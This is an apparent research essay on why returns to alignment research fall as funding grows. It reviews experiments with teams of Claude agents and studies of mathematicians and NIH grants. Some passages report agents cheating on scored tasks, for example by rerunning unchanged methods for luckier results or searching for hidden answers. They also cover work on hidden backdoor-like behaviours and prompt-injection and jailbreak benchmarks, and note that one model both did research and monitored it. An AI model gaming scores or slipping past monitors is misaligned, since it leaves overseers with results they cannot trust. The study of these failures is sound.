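The high score did not carry over to a production model. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, and gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this method the most effective, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, while another had reached 0.97. The researchers suspect that the way they drew out Sonnet 4's existing knowledge was too simple.

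The agents' methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. Some of the agents' progress therefore came from peculiarities of two small models and one dataset. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts, and some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. As a measure of research output, the rise from 0.23 to 0.97 overstates what the agents discovered.

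### Ten alignment failures

In a larger study published in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each attempt was a complete training method that ran for about half an hour on one processor. Its score was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result, averaged over three to five benchmarks.

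The best score rose over successive attempts for all ten faults, but this does not show that returns stayed constant, because a best score can never fall and some rise is normal in any search. Final scores differed widely. The agents closed 96 per cent of the gap for reward hacking in 44 attempts, but only 26 per cent for sycophancy in 221. Both runs used the same agents and small model, so the difference must come from the problems or the way the benchmarks measure them.

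In the sycophancy work, Chen and colleagues also tested what a new tool could do. They limited one team of agents to ordinary supervised training, with any data the agents could construct. The team's best method closed 4.5 per cent of the gap, although the team made more attempts than any other. A second team, which could also train the model to match the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, closed 18.7 per cent. The first team had used up the good options among its permitted methods, while much better ones lay outside them. A funder who saw only the first team's results might conclude that the problem itself was exhausted.

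Returns can also fall while scores keep rising. Chen and colleagues took methods from different places in the ranking and tested them with Petri, a tool that holds long conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour and grades it from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads, the untrained model scored 8.7. The median method lowered this to 2.5 and the best to 2.1. For deception, the best method did no better than the median one. The benchmarks may have stopped measuring anything the audit could detect, or the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn, but four methods for each of two faults are too few to tell.

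These methods generalised better than those from April. They worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Optimising several benchmarks at once probably helped. When one team optimised for only one prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but closed only 2 per cent on a second and widened the gap by 12 per cent on a third.

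Agents can also search for fixes directly on a production model. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and in about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72 per cent, though this comparison covers only those ten faults.

### Why human ideas did not help

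Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. In 30 runs, the agents started from one of these ideas, which they had to implement faithfully before they could change or abandon it. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups of runs reached similar scores.

A further experiment on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, helps to explain this. Teams of five agents were given no human idea, one shared idea or five different ideas, with seven runs of each kind. Teams with five different ideas searched more widely at first. The entropy of their attempts across families of methods was 1.9 bits, about what four equally popular families would give, compared with 1.5 bits for teams with a shared idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts. In the second half of the runs,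 all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly what results when ten of the last eleven attempts belong to one family. The teams given no human idea finished with the highest average, though the difference was within the margin of error.

This seems to contradict the April study, where different starting points helped a great deal. The August result comes from more runs, but the April agents also started with vague directions and had to work out their own versions, while the August agents started with complete proposals. Wen and colleagues had also tried giving agents a large pool of specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance, which worked much worse than vague directions. Many of those ideas were again about self-training, and many that sounded sensible failed in practice. The August agents may also have been quicker to find the leading method and copy it from the shared leaderboard.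 A funder can conclude that a varied start helps only if something keeps the agents from converging afterwards.

To steer the agents away from familiar ideas, Chen and colleagues added two runs in which agents could train a method only if a second model judged it sufficiently surprising. The best score for sycophancy rose from 23 to 34 per cent, and the score for power seeking stayed at 41 per cent. The gain on sycophancy is weak evidence that good ideas remained outside the usual family of methods, because it comes from a single run and the new method did worse than the old one in the Petri audit. On power seeking, the more novel method did clearly better in the audit.

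### Convergence without contact

The agents can converge without seeing each other's work. Anthropic reports that 98 per cent of the methods for reducing sycophancy used one published technique, in which the model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues found that 95 per cent of the methods for reducing power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They attribute this to the dominant literature, which every agent had read.

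Independent reruns show the same tendency. In 2026 one alignment team had four to six Claude agents try to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The agents found that the official score was already at its maximum, so they invented harder tests and worked on those. When the researchers repeated the experiment with one fewer agent, the new agents also decided that the score was useless, built stronger tests and tried equivalent strategies.

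The same researchers twice asked agents to gather evidence that people in AI safety were adopting Claude's opinions, using a different Claude model the second time. Both times, the agents worked out Claude's share of the contributions to a widely used testing framework and made this their main evidence, although nobody had suggested it.

Copies of the same agent tend to choose the same problems, so separating them into isolated teams will not make their ideas independent. The usual formula for duplicated work understates the duplication among these copies because it assumes that researchers choose problems at random.

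### Ten agents together or apart

Wang and colleagues measured what identical AI agents gain from working together. They gave each agent 12 hours and used twelve tasks, which ranged from formal mathematics to speeding up the low-level code that runs neural networks on graphics processors. Some agents worked alone, and the researchers kept the best result. Others worked in teams of ten that shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles.

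When identical agents work independently, the returns to adding more of them fall quickly, even though the last agent is as capable as the first and its task is no harder. Only the best attempt counts, and each further attempt is less likely to beat the record, as in Kortum's search model. In the experiments, 20 agents achieved between 60 and 94 per cent of the improvement that about 100 agents did.

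A team of ten agents scored 10 per cent higher on average than the best of ten separate agents, and scored higher on eight of the twelve tasks. On the machine-learning task where single agents averaged 52, the best of ten averaged 69 and a team of ten averaged 79. Both arrangements used the same number of agents for the same time, so the extra gain must come from sharing, and at this team size the benefits of communication outweighed the overhead. Agents mostly posted what they had tried and how it scored, with labels such as WIN and FAIL.

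Communication stopped being worthwhile in much larger teams. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested such teams, a single team scored lower with 100 agents than with 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent on all four. On two of them, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents who never communicated. Depletion can't explain the lower scores, because a team that had run out of improvements would keep the score it already had.

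The researchers suggest that copying makes a large team converge on one solution. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. However, they ran each large team only one to five times. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index also showed only the newest and unread posts, so agents may have missed older findings.

Adding a second agent helped more than giving one agent extra time. On the same machine-learning task, a single agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours each, also twelve hours in total, averaged about five points more.

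### Managers and divided work

Wang and colleagues also replaced the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned the work and collected the reports. On all three tasks they report, the managed teams did worse than both teams with a forum and separate agents. On a task about locating the source of groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68, while the average team with a forum scored 77. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through it. Because the experiment both added a manager and removed the forum, either change may have caused the lower scores.

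Other researchers got better results from a lead agent. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild 200 programs without seeing the original code. Teams with a lead did better than a single agent, although they cost three to seven times as much. Wang and colleagues ran a harder test by comparing arrangements with equal numbers of agents. Rebuilding a program also requires someone to fit the parts together, unlike a contest for the best single score.

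In Samway and colleagues' experiments, how much extra workers helped depended on their task. A strong lead worked with 2, 4, 8 or 16 copies of a cheaper model. When the workers explored the program and planned, two of them raised the score by 3.2 per cent over the lead alone, and sixteen raised it by 7.1 per cent. When they wrote or checked code, the gains stopped after four workers. More code writers split the program into more files for the lead to combine, and more checkers found little that was new. Conflicting edits were not the reason, because the agents rarely edited the same file.

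With output measured as the improvement over the lead working alone, eight times as many planners produced 2.2 times as much, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.38. This estimate is rough: it comes from single runs and depends on the scale of the score. But the workers were identical, so none of the shortfall can come from talent dilution.

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded every message and file in 1,902 runs with teams of up to 16 copies of one Claude model. Merely telling one agent that it was the coordinator did not make it the centre of communication or reliably improve success.

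The number of messages at first grew almost with the square of team size, as the number of pairs of agents does. But much of this growth came from a single round of introductions, and it levelled off in the largest teams as agents switched to messages addressed to everyone. When eight agents shared a task with only four parts, the four with nothing to do sent 62 per cent of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. Making teams of eight communicate through shared files cut the text they produced by about 42 per cent on tasks that needed many messages, but added overhead on other tasks.

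Destefanis and Aste also found a failure that more capable agents would probably not have avoided. Ten teams of eight agents attempted a calculation, with each agent taking one step. All ten failed because they never agreed whether to round at every step or only at the end. Every team discussed rounding, but the decision involved two agents' steps and neither agent was responsible for it. A human group that divides a research project too finely can lose work in the same way.

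### Where more agents do harm

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight web-development tasks and counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while the total kept growing. This is weak evidence that eight is the ideal team size, since an agent may use fewer tokens because it has less to do. Token counts also don't measure the quality of the software.

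In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) give a better idea of how much the task matters. They compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. Teams ranged from 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily, to 70 per cent worse on a planning task whose steps depend on each other. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on the planning task.

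The experiments held total computing power fixed, so each added agent left less for the others. Part of the loss from adding agents therefore comes from a shortage of computing power, as when an alignment team hires people but keeps the same machines. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could already solve more than 45 per cent of a task, because there was little left to gain and coordination still added overhead. The statistical model fitted to the results explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, so the 45 per cent threshold is a tendency across these tasks and may not hold for a particular one.

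### From agents to human researchers

All the team-size experiments used tasks with a score or a fixed set of tests, and few alignment agendas have either. Agents can also pursue a score in unintended ways. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result. When Destefanis and Aste removed the hidden answers to their tasks, agents still searched for them in four-fifths of runs. Wen and colleagues describe researchers as the bottleneck today, but they expect good tests of whether an idea works to become the scarce input. If a funder adds agents to an agenda without such tests, the agents may produce more results without making more progress.

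The experiments were also short, most lasting between 12 hours and a week. They can show duplication and crowding, but not the depletion of an agenda over several years or the time newcomers need to learn a field. Wang and colleagues' teams of up to 100 agents come closest to the experiment Trammell proposed for finding the limit on useful parallel work, but teams that large were tested on only four tasks. Chen and colleagues warn that some alignment failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, in which case even agents could no longer try hundreds of fixes.

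Agents probably duplicate more work than human colleagues do, because copies share the same training and so have the same preferences and blind spots. A mathematician and a programmer working on the same agenda will usually notice different things. But agents can read a colleague's code in seconds and have no career reason to hide a finding, so sharing may be easier for them than for people. A λ measured on agents could therefore be too low or too high for people.

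Shared blind spots also make the results harder to trust. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and checked it for cheating, so an error the model cannot recognise could get past both the researcher and the monitor.

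## Separating the causes when they act together

Experimenters can exclude talent dilution by running copies of the same AI agent, but funders of human research have no equivalent method. When a research agenda staffed by people expands, the headcount, the share of newcomers and the stock of past results all rise together, so a curve of output against headcount shows only their combined effect. If output per head has halved, depletion could account for the whole decline, or each of the three causes could have reduced output per head by about a fifth.

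The curve of progress per researcher can fall even when none of the causes is at work. Suppose 20 researchers improve one safety test by 10 per cent a year. The agenda then adds two more tests, each with its own 20 researchers, who also achieve 10 per cent. The average improvement is still 10 per cent but headcount has tripled, so progress per researcher seems to have dropped by two-thirds. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* warns of this mistake in national statistics, where total research spending can rise because the economy has gained new industries. A funder should therefore draw a separate curve for each line of work.

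### Shortages to exclude first

Several other problems can produce the same curve, and some are cheap to fix. The easiest to check is a shortage of computing power. If 20 researchers shared 400 processors and 60 now share the same 400, each has about seven instead of 20. Output per researcher may then fall because experiments have to wait for processors. The funder can choose a few teams at random and restore their old allowance for three months. If their output recovers, the research agenda needs more processors.

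Limited access to models can make newcomers look less talented than they are. Researchers inside an AI company can study the internals of its newest system, while outsiders often have to use smaller open models. If most newcomers are outsiders, they may produce less than incumbents for that reason alone. Comparing newcomers who have access with newcomers who don't would show how much access affects output.

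A shortage of mentors also looks like talent dilution, because it mainly affects people who are still learning. Fabian Waldinger studied German universities after leading scientists left during the Nazi era. The departed scientists' doctoral students did worse, but their remaining colleagues did not become less productive. Borjas and Doran cite both results in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012).

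Poor incentives are more likely to look like depletion. If a funder starts renewing grants based on the number of papers, experienced researchers may switch to small, safe projects. A panel would then rate their work lower, even though ambitious problems remain. The funder can check whether the decline began when it changed its terms and whether teams on the old terms escaped it.

### Three comparisons

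Once these explanations are out of the way, the funder needs comparisons in which only one of the three causes varies.

A study can measure depletion by comparing the same people's output over time, in groups of the old size. Their productivity may still change with age. Rauber and Ursprung (2005) found that the output of German academic economists followed a life cycle that differed by cohort and by ability. A study can correct for this by also following researchers with similar experience in an agenda that didn't grow. If the original group fell to 0.70 of its old output and the comparison group fell to 0.93, the agenda itself explains a fall to only about 0.75 (0.70 divided by 0.93).

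Measuring talent dilution requires comparing new and established researchers on similar problems. The simplest way is to assign both groups problems drawn at random from the same list and have a panel rate the results without knowing who produced them. Both groups also need the same computing power and support. This comparison still can't separate ability from experience, which Ekerdt and Wu could not fully do for inventors either.

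To measure coordination overhead, the same people should work in groups of different sizes. A research lead could put 12 people into three teams of four for one project and a single team of 12 for the next, while another 12 do this in the opposite order, so that practice doesn't favour either arrangement. This test misses most duplicated work, which depends on how many people across the whole research agenda choose the same problem. The lead has to estimate duplication separately, using a list of current projects.

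### An agenda that tripled in size

Suppose an agenda grows from 20 to 60 researchers and output per head falls to 42 per cent of its old level. Total output then rises by only 26 per cent. The funder has already checked computing power, model access, mentoring and incentives.

The funder first asks the original 20 researchers to work for six months as they did before the expansion, in groups of the old size and with nobody new to supervise. They produce 70% of what they used to. Neither weaker colleagues nor a larger group can explain the drop, so the funder attributes it to problem depletion.

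Next it gives newcomers and incumbents matched problems, and the newcomers produce 0.70 of an incumbent's output. (The two figures of 0.70 are equal by coincidence.) Newcomers are two-thirds of the staff, so average ability relative to the incumbents is

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.80

Depletion and dilution together would reduce output per head to 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. The actual figure is 0.42, which leaves a factor of 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.75. The funder attributes this remainder to coordination overhead and duplicated work.

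The percentage points lost to each cause depend on the order in which the funder counts them. If depletion comes first, it takes output from 1.00 to 0.70, a loss of 30 points. If it comes last, it takes output from 0.60 to 0.42, a loss of only 18. Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn the product into a sum:

ln 0.42 = ln 0.70 + ln 0.80 + ln 0.75

−0.868 = −0.357 − 0.223 − 0.288

Dividing each term by the total gives 41 per cent for depletion, 26 per cent for dilution, and 33 per cent for coordination and duplication.

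The 33 per cent is the least reliable share because nobody measured it. It includes any error in the other two factors and the effect of any cause the funder forgot. If the factors of 0.70 and 0.80 could each be wrong by 0.05, the remainder could be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.86, and its share from 48 to 17 per cent.

A direct measurement is therefore worth making. Suppose the group-size experiment and the list of projects together suggest a factor of 0.85 instead of 0.75. The three causes would then account for a fall in output per head to only 0.48, not the observed 0.42. Something else must have reduced output by a further 12 per cent, and the funder should recheck the shortages it thought it had ruled out.

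Multiplying the factors also assumes that the causes don't affect each other, which may be wrong. Newcomers might do nearly as well as incumbents on easy problems but much worse on hard ones, in which case talent dilution reduces returns more as the easy problems run out. The matched problems should therefore come from the agenda's current list, because an older, easier set would overstate how well newcomers do on the problems that remain.

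### When newcomers get easier problems

Research leads often give newcomers the easier problems, which is sensible management but biases the comparison with incumbents. Suppose the newcomers' 0.70 was measured on their ordinary work, and they would have produced only 0.50 on the same problems as the incumbents. Average ability is then 0.67 instead of 0.80, and the remainder rises to 0.90.

Incumbents may instead keep the most promising problems and leave the rest to newcomers. If the newcomers would have produced 0.85 on equally promising problems, average ability is 0.90 and the remainder falls to 0.67.

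| Newcomers' output on matched problems | Average ability | Remainder | Depletion | Dilution | Coordination and duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 41% | 12% | 47% |

Dilution can therefore appear to be the largest or the smallest cause of the same record of output. The funder should probably look at hiring and training in the case shown in the first row, and at how the group works in the case shown in the last.

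The table holds depletion constant, but the way leads assign problems can also distort that. If newcomers take all the easy problems, incumbents get only hard ones, and their output falls even if the agenda still produces as many easy problems as before. The test of the original 20 therefore also needs problems drawn at random from the whole list.

### Whether the best firms declined too

Few organisations have run all these comparisons, but two studies of existing records separate some of the causes. *Are ideas being fished out?* (Klüppel and Knott, 2023) found that the highest research productivity among American firms had risen over time. It should have fallen if ideas were running out for everyone.

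Klüppel and Knott also estimated how firms' existing knowledge affected their production of new knowledge, and found a positive effect. This means that φ is above zero, although some easy ideas may still have been used up. Even after they allowed for knowledge and research labour, research productivity declined from year to year. They conclude that depletion does not seem to explain the decline, and offer only preliminary evidence of what does.

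A rising maximum is weaker evidence than it looks. It can rise just because there are more firms, since the best of many tends to be better than the best of a few. The best firm may also be in a different business each year. Hughes's *Some Firms Still Gain from R&D* describes earlier work in which Knott calculated a "research quotient", which measures each company's return to R&D. The quotient had fallen by 65 per cent over three decades, while the highest quotient had risen, both among all public firms and within industries. But when Knott divided firms into narrower groups, the highest quotient fell over time.

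This pattern fits an economy in which individual fields run out of easy ideas and successful companies move to new ones. Knott's example is the telephone: the market for landlines shrank, but mobile phones created a much larger one. An alignment agenda is more like landlines than the whole economy, so the result for narrow groups is more relevant, and that result is compatible with depletion.

A funder could apply the same test to its own teams, but an agenda might have only eight teams, and one lucky result can determine which looks best. Comparing the average of the top quarter over several years would be safer. If the top teams have stayed as productive while the rest have declined, good problems probably remain for teams that can find them.

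### Soviet mathematicians in America

Borjas and Doran studied what happened when a field gained researchers who were more able than those already there. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West for decades and had specialised differently. They wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, including 336 to the United States.

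The mathematicians who later moved to the United States had published an average of 17.8 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 6.7 for American mathematicians. Because the newcomers had been so productive, talent dilution cannot explain any losses that followed their arrival.

For each of some 29,000 American mathematicians, Borjas and Doran measured the correlation between the person's earlier choice of fields and that of Soviet mathematicians. They then compared each person's output before and after 1992, adjusting for experience. Those whose work overlapped more with Soviet research lost more output. Going from no correlation to a perfect one reduced output by 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers by 2008. That is about a third of what the average American published in the period, but few people can have lost that much, because even among the ten most prolific Americans the highest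 correlation was 0.63.

The quarter of mathematicians with the most overlap published about 4,000 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, 21 per cent fewer than the roughly 5,060 predicted from their earlier careers. These predictions are rough, since the same method underestimated the output of the quarter with the least overlap by nearly 30 per cent of what they published.

The total number of papers published in the United States hardly changed. American mathematicians together published about 607 fewer papers a year than predicted, the Soviet émigrés there published 371, and the net difference was not statistically significant. A department that looked only at its new colleagues would have seen excellent researchers, but their marginal return, measured in papers nationwide, was close to zero.

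Gradual depletion is an unlikely explanation. If a field had been running out of problems, everyone publishing in it should have suffered, but the loss remained about the same size when the analysis allowed for separate trends in each field. Sudden depletion is harder to exclude, because Soviet theorems may have settled questions that particular Americans were still working on. But Soviet knowledge helped some mathematicians. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years until a Soviet visitor brought methods that nobody in America could offer.

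Crowding remains, but much of it was competition for a limited number of jobs and journal pages rather than coordination overhead or duplicated work. Between 1990 and 1994, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in departments that trained PhD students grew only from 6,008 to 6,147. Federal funding for university research in mathematics fell slightly in real terms during the decade. Young mathematicians were about ten percentage points more likely to leave a department if it hired an émigré, while older ones were unaffected. Many of those displaced took jobs with less time for research.

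Comparisons between countries support this account. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were larger where more able émigrés had arrived and where mathematicians competed more in international journals. Borjas and Doran conclude that competition for jobs and for journal space both mattered.

Counting papers is a poor way to measure research in a field whose journals print a fixed number of articles, because the total can't rise much however many good theorems people prove. Citations to American mathematics, including the émigrés' work, exceeded the prediction by about 1,400 a year, but this difference was not significant either.

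An alignment funder that pays for new positions avoids part of this loss, because the newcomers don't take existing researchers' jobs. They may still compete with those researchers for places at conferences, posts at AI companies and the attention of senior researchers. The funder should check which resources stayed fixed as the agenda grew before blaming meetings or duplicated projects for diminishing returns.

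### How one cause produces another

The three shares in the example show where output was lost, but the burden of knowledge that Benjamin Jones described may have caused all three losses. Researchers who have more to learn can train for longer, or specialise and rely on colleagues for the rest.

In his model, an invention requires knowledge from a whole field, so someone who masters half of the field needs one partner and someone who masters a quarter needs three. People devote a similar share of their lifetime earnings to education whichever field they choose. Those in a field with twice as much to learn therefore master half as large a share of it, and their teams are about twice as large.

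Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors per American patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about eight months per decade, and solo inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents. Fields that built on more earlier patents had larger teams and narrower specialists, but the age at first invention was about 29 in nearly all fields, as the model predicts.

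Jones gives the microprocessor as an example of such teamwork. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

In the example of 60 researchers, past discoveries could therefore lower all three factors. Established researchers have more to read before they can solve the next problem, which looks like depletion. Newcomers need longer training, so they do worse on matched problems at first. Projects need more specialists, which adds coordination overhead. In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in much the same way as depletion does, so an estimate of φ from total output would not distinguish the two.

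How much output a funder can recover depends on why groups became larger. If hiring was too fast, smaller groups should restore some of the lost output. But if each project now needs four kinds of expert, a team of two can't finish it. To tell these causes apart, the funder can compare how many specialists were needed on projects that began before and after the expansion. It can also compare an older branch of the agenda with a newer one that has about as many people. If the older branch needs larger teams for similar results, the accumulated knowledge is a likely reason, and good surveys, courses and shared tools may help more than a smaller staff.

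## Deciding whether to move the money

Moving money from one agenda to another raises total output only if the second gains more than the first loses. Falling returns in the first are therefore not enough to justify the move, and the funder also has to estimate the marginal return in the second. Whether that return is higher depends on why returns fell in the first. If good problems have become scarce there, they may still be plentiful in the second, but a shortage of able recruits can affect both.

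### Ten positions, one cause at a time

Suppose a funder pays for 60 researchers on one agenda and 20 on another, and considers moving ten positions from the larger to the smaller. The table gives the combined output of both agendas when only one of the three causes is at work. It assumes that every researcher costs the same, that switching agendas costs nothing, and that a unit of output is equally valuable in both.

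| Cause | Output now | Ten positions moved | No positions moved, work reorganised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem depletion | 828 points | 849 | no change |
| Talent dilution, one shared pool | 1,789 results | 1,789 | no change |
| Talent dilution, separate pools | 2,444 results | 2,510 | no change |
| Coordination overhead | work of 40.8 people | 46.8 | 58.8 |
| Duplicated work | 55 problems | 58 | 80 |

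In the depletion case, each agenda has its own ranked list of unsolved problems, the k-th problem is worth 100/k points, and each researcher solves one. An agenda that shrinks loses its least valuable projects first. Moving ten positions from the larger agenda to the smaller one loses problems 51 to 60 on the larger agenda's list, worth 18.07 points, and adds problems 21 to 30 on the smaller agenda's list, worth 39.72. The net gain of about 21.7 points is less than 3 per cent of total output, but the ten positions now yield more than twice as much as before.

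This gain disappears unless the second agenda's problems are worth at least 45 per cent as much as problems of the same rank in the first. The second agenda must also be fresh, which a small agenda may not be. If its 20 researchers work on an old subject in which others have already solved the best 100 problems, ten more people would take on problems 121 to 130. Those are worth only 8 points, so the move would lose about ten points.

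The two lists must also be distinct. If researchers on both agendas work on the same problems under different names, 80 researchers will solve the same 80 problems however the funder splits them between the agendas. Sparse coding and pragmatic interpretability are close enough that a funder should ask both groups what they plan to work on next and check for overlap before treating one as a fresh alternative to the other.

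Moving money does not help with talent dilution if both agendas recruit from the same pool. When the funder closes ten positions in the larger agenda, the ten least able researchers leave. They are also the best candidates still available for the ten new positions in the smaller agenda, so the same 80 people keep working and total output does not change. The table uses the Pareto pool of 10,000 candidates from the earlier example, but the result holds for any pool if each person is equally productive in either agenda.

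The move does help if the second agenda needs different skills and would attract people who would never have applied to the first. An agenda built on mathematical proofs, for example, might attract complexity theorists who don't want to train autoencoders. If each agenda has its own pool of 10,000 people, moving ten positions raises output by 2.7 per cent. Real pools probably overlap in part, so the gain probably lies between zero and 2.7 per cent.

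For coordination overhead, the table uses the team-size model with c = 0.01, so each colleague takes up 1 per cent of a person's week. Sixty people then do the work of 24.6, less than the 25.5 that 50 people would do, because the group has grown past the size at which output peaks. Moving ten people out therefore raises output in both agendas. But splitting the 60 into two independent teams of 30 raises output by 18.0, three times the gain of 6.0 from moving, and nobody has to learn a new subject. Once the funder has split the group, also moving ten positions would add only about 0.5.

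The figure of 58.8 assumes that the work can be divided and that the two teams of 30 neither consult nor duplicate each other. If all 60 people are building one system, the two teams would still have to agree on how its parts fit together. Splitting would remain better than moving the money until duplication wasted the work of 12 people, or 28 per cent of what the two teams produce.

Duplicated work is the easiest case to fix without moving money. Suppose each agenda has 60 equally good problems and everyone chooses at random. The 80 researchers would cover about 55 problems. Moving ten of them to the smaller agenda would raise the total by about three. If research leads instead gave everyone a different problem, the 80 researchers would cover 80. A funder might accept slightly fewer so that a second team could check some important results.

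When several causes act together, the cheap reorganisation should come first, because it changes the marginal return in the first agenda and moving the money may no longer be worthwhile. In the coordination example, moving the ten positions first would have produced an improvement of 6.0, while changing who reports to whom would have produced one of 18.0.

### What it costs to change direction

The table leaves out switching costs. The best evidence on them comes from medicine, where the American National Institutes of Health (NIH) regularly tries to steer scientists towards neglected topics. In a targeted call, it sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to change what scientists study, based on their decisions about whether to apply.

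The method compares how much a larger fund and a topic closer to a scientist's earlier papers each raise the chance that the scientist applies. If a scientist is as likely to apply to a funding call with a lot of money on a distant topic as to one with little money on a close topic, the difference in funding measures how much money it takes to offset the distance. The sample covered about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and the average chance of an application was about 1 in 1,800.

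Similarity to a call mattered far more to scientists than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. One standard deviation of similarity was worth as much to scientists as a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year.

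A standard deviation is a small change in research direction. In the appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers lists three possible next projects, spaced a standard deviation apart, for a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. All three concern viruses, and two are vaccine studies in the same species. For a larger shift of 30 per cent, Myers (2019) estimates in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides.

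These sums are research grants, so they still pay for research by the scientists who win them. According to the published abstract, the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. Raw averages in the appendix fit this only partly. Applicants to targeted calls had published about as many papers as other applicants beforehand (17.3 against 17.5, counting only papers on which they were first or last author), but they published more afterwards (10.3 against 9.0).

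The estimates may also be too high. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, so scientists may already have disliked those topics. If unpopular topics were given more money, scientists would look less responsive to money than they are. Lobbying by patient groups could have the opposite effect, because it tends to favour diseases where scientific opportunities are good.

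An alignment funder would probably pay less than a biomedical funder to get researchers to change topics, though nobody has measured the difference. Myers points out that a single piece of biomedical equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, whereas someone who moves from autoencoders to debate can keep the same computers. But specialised knowledge and personal taste also discourage scientists from changing topics, and this would still be true in alignment. A person who has spent four years looking inside neural networks would have to learn how to run experiments with human judges, and might find them dull.

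Funding also seems to change what researchers work on only for a while. Myers compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers and moved closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. A funder that wants people to stay in the second agenda may have to keep paying for it, or choose people who already wanted to work on it. Almost no major science funder pays researchers for the adjustment itself, such as a year learning new methods with no papers due at the end.

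Researchers who switch subjects may also do worse work. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill et al., 2025), a study of millions of papers and patents, found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. People may switch because their old work was going badly, which would exaggerate the penalty, but the study also found a penalty when outside events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, pulled researchers into new topics.

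In the depletion example, the ten who move must be at least 45 per cent as productive as specialists in the smaller agenda, or the move reduces output. The same threshold applies to the value of the new problems, and the two percentages multiply. If the new problems are worth 80 per cent as much and the people who move are 70 per cent as productive, the ten positions yield 56 per cent of the original 39.72 points, and the net gain shrinks from 21.7 points to about 4.

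A temporary loss matters less. Suppose the ten produce nothing for a year while they learn, then work as well as anyone. If equally good problems keep arriving, the funder loses 18.07 points in the first year and gains 21.7 in each later one, so it breaks even after about a year and ten months. A funder with two-year grants would see almost no benefit by the end of the grant, even though the move was worth making.

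### Moving people or hiring new ones

A funder can move positions to the smaller agenda without making anyone give up a subject they know, by not replacing researchers who leave the larger one. If a tenth of the 60 researchers leave each year, this frees six positions in the first year and about five in the second, so the funder can advertise ten positions in the smaller agenda in less than two years.

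New entrants have to learn how to do research as well as the subject, and they may be weaker than the people already there, but they have little to unlearn. The American Economic Association concludes from Myers's results that it is expensive to redirect scientists once their careers have begun. It should be cheaper to influence what people choose at the start, for example by paying for doctoral places or a first year of training in the second agenda.

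Myers's estimates apply most directly to researchers who can refuse to change subjects. The scientists in the study could ignore a targeted call and apply for an ordinary NIH grant in their own subject. A researcher whose alignment position ends may not have that option. The funder can then redirect researchers without paying them much more, but they still have to do the work of switching, and some will take jobs outside alignment instead. Counting the positions opened in the second agenda would not show how many researchers left.

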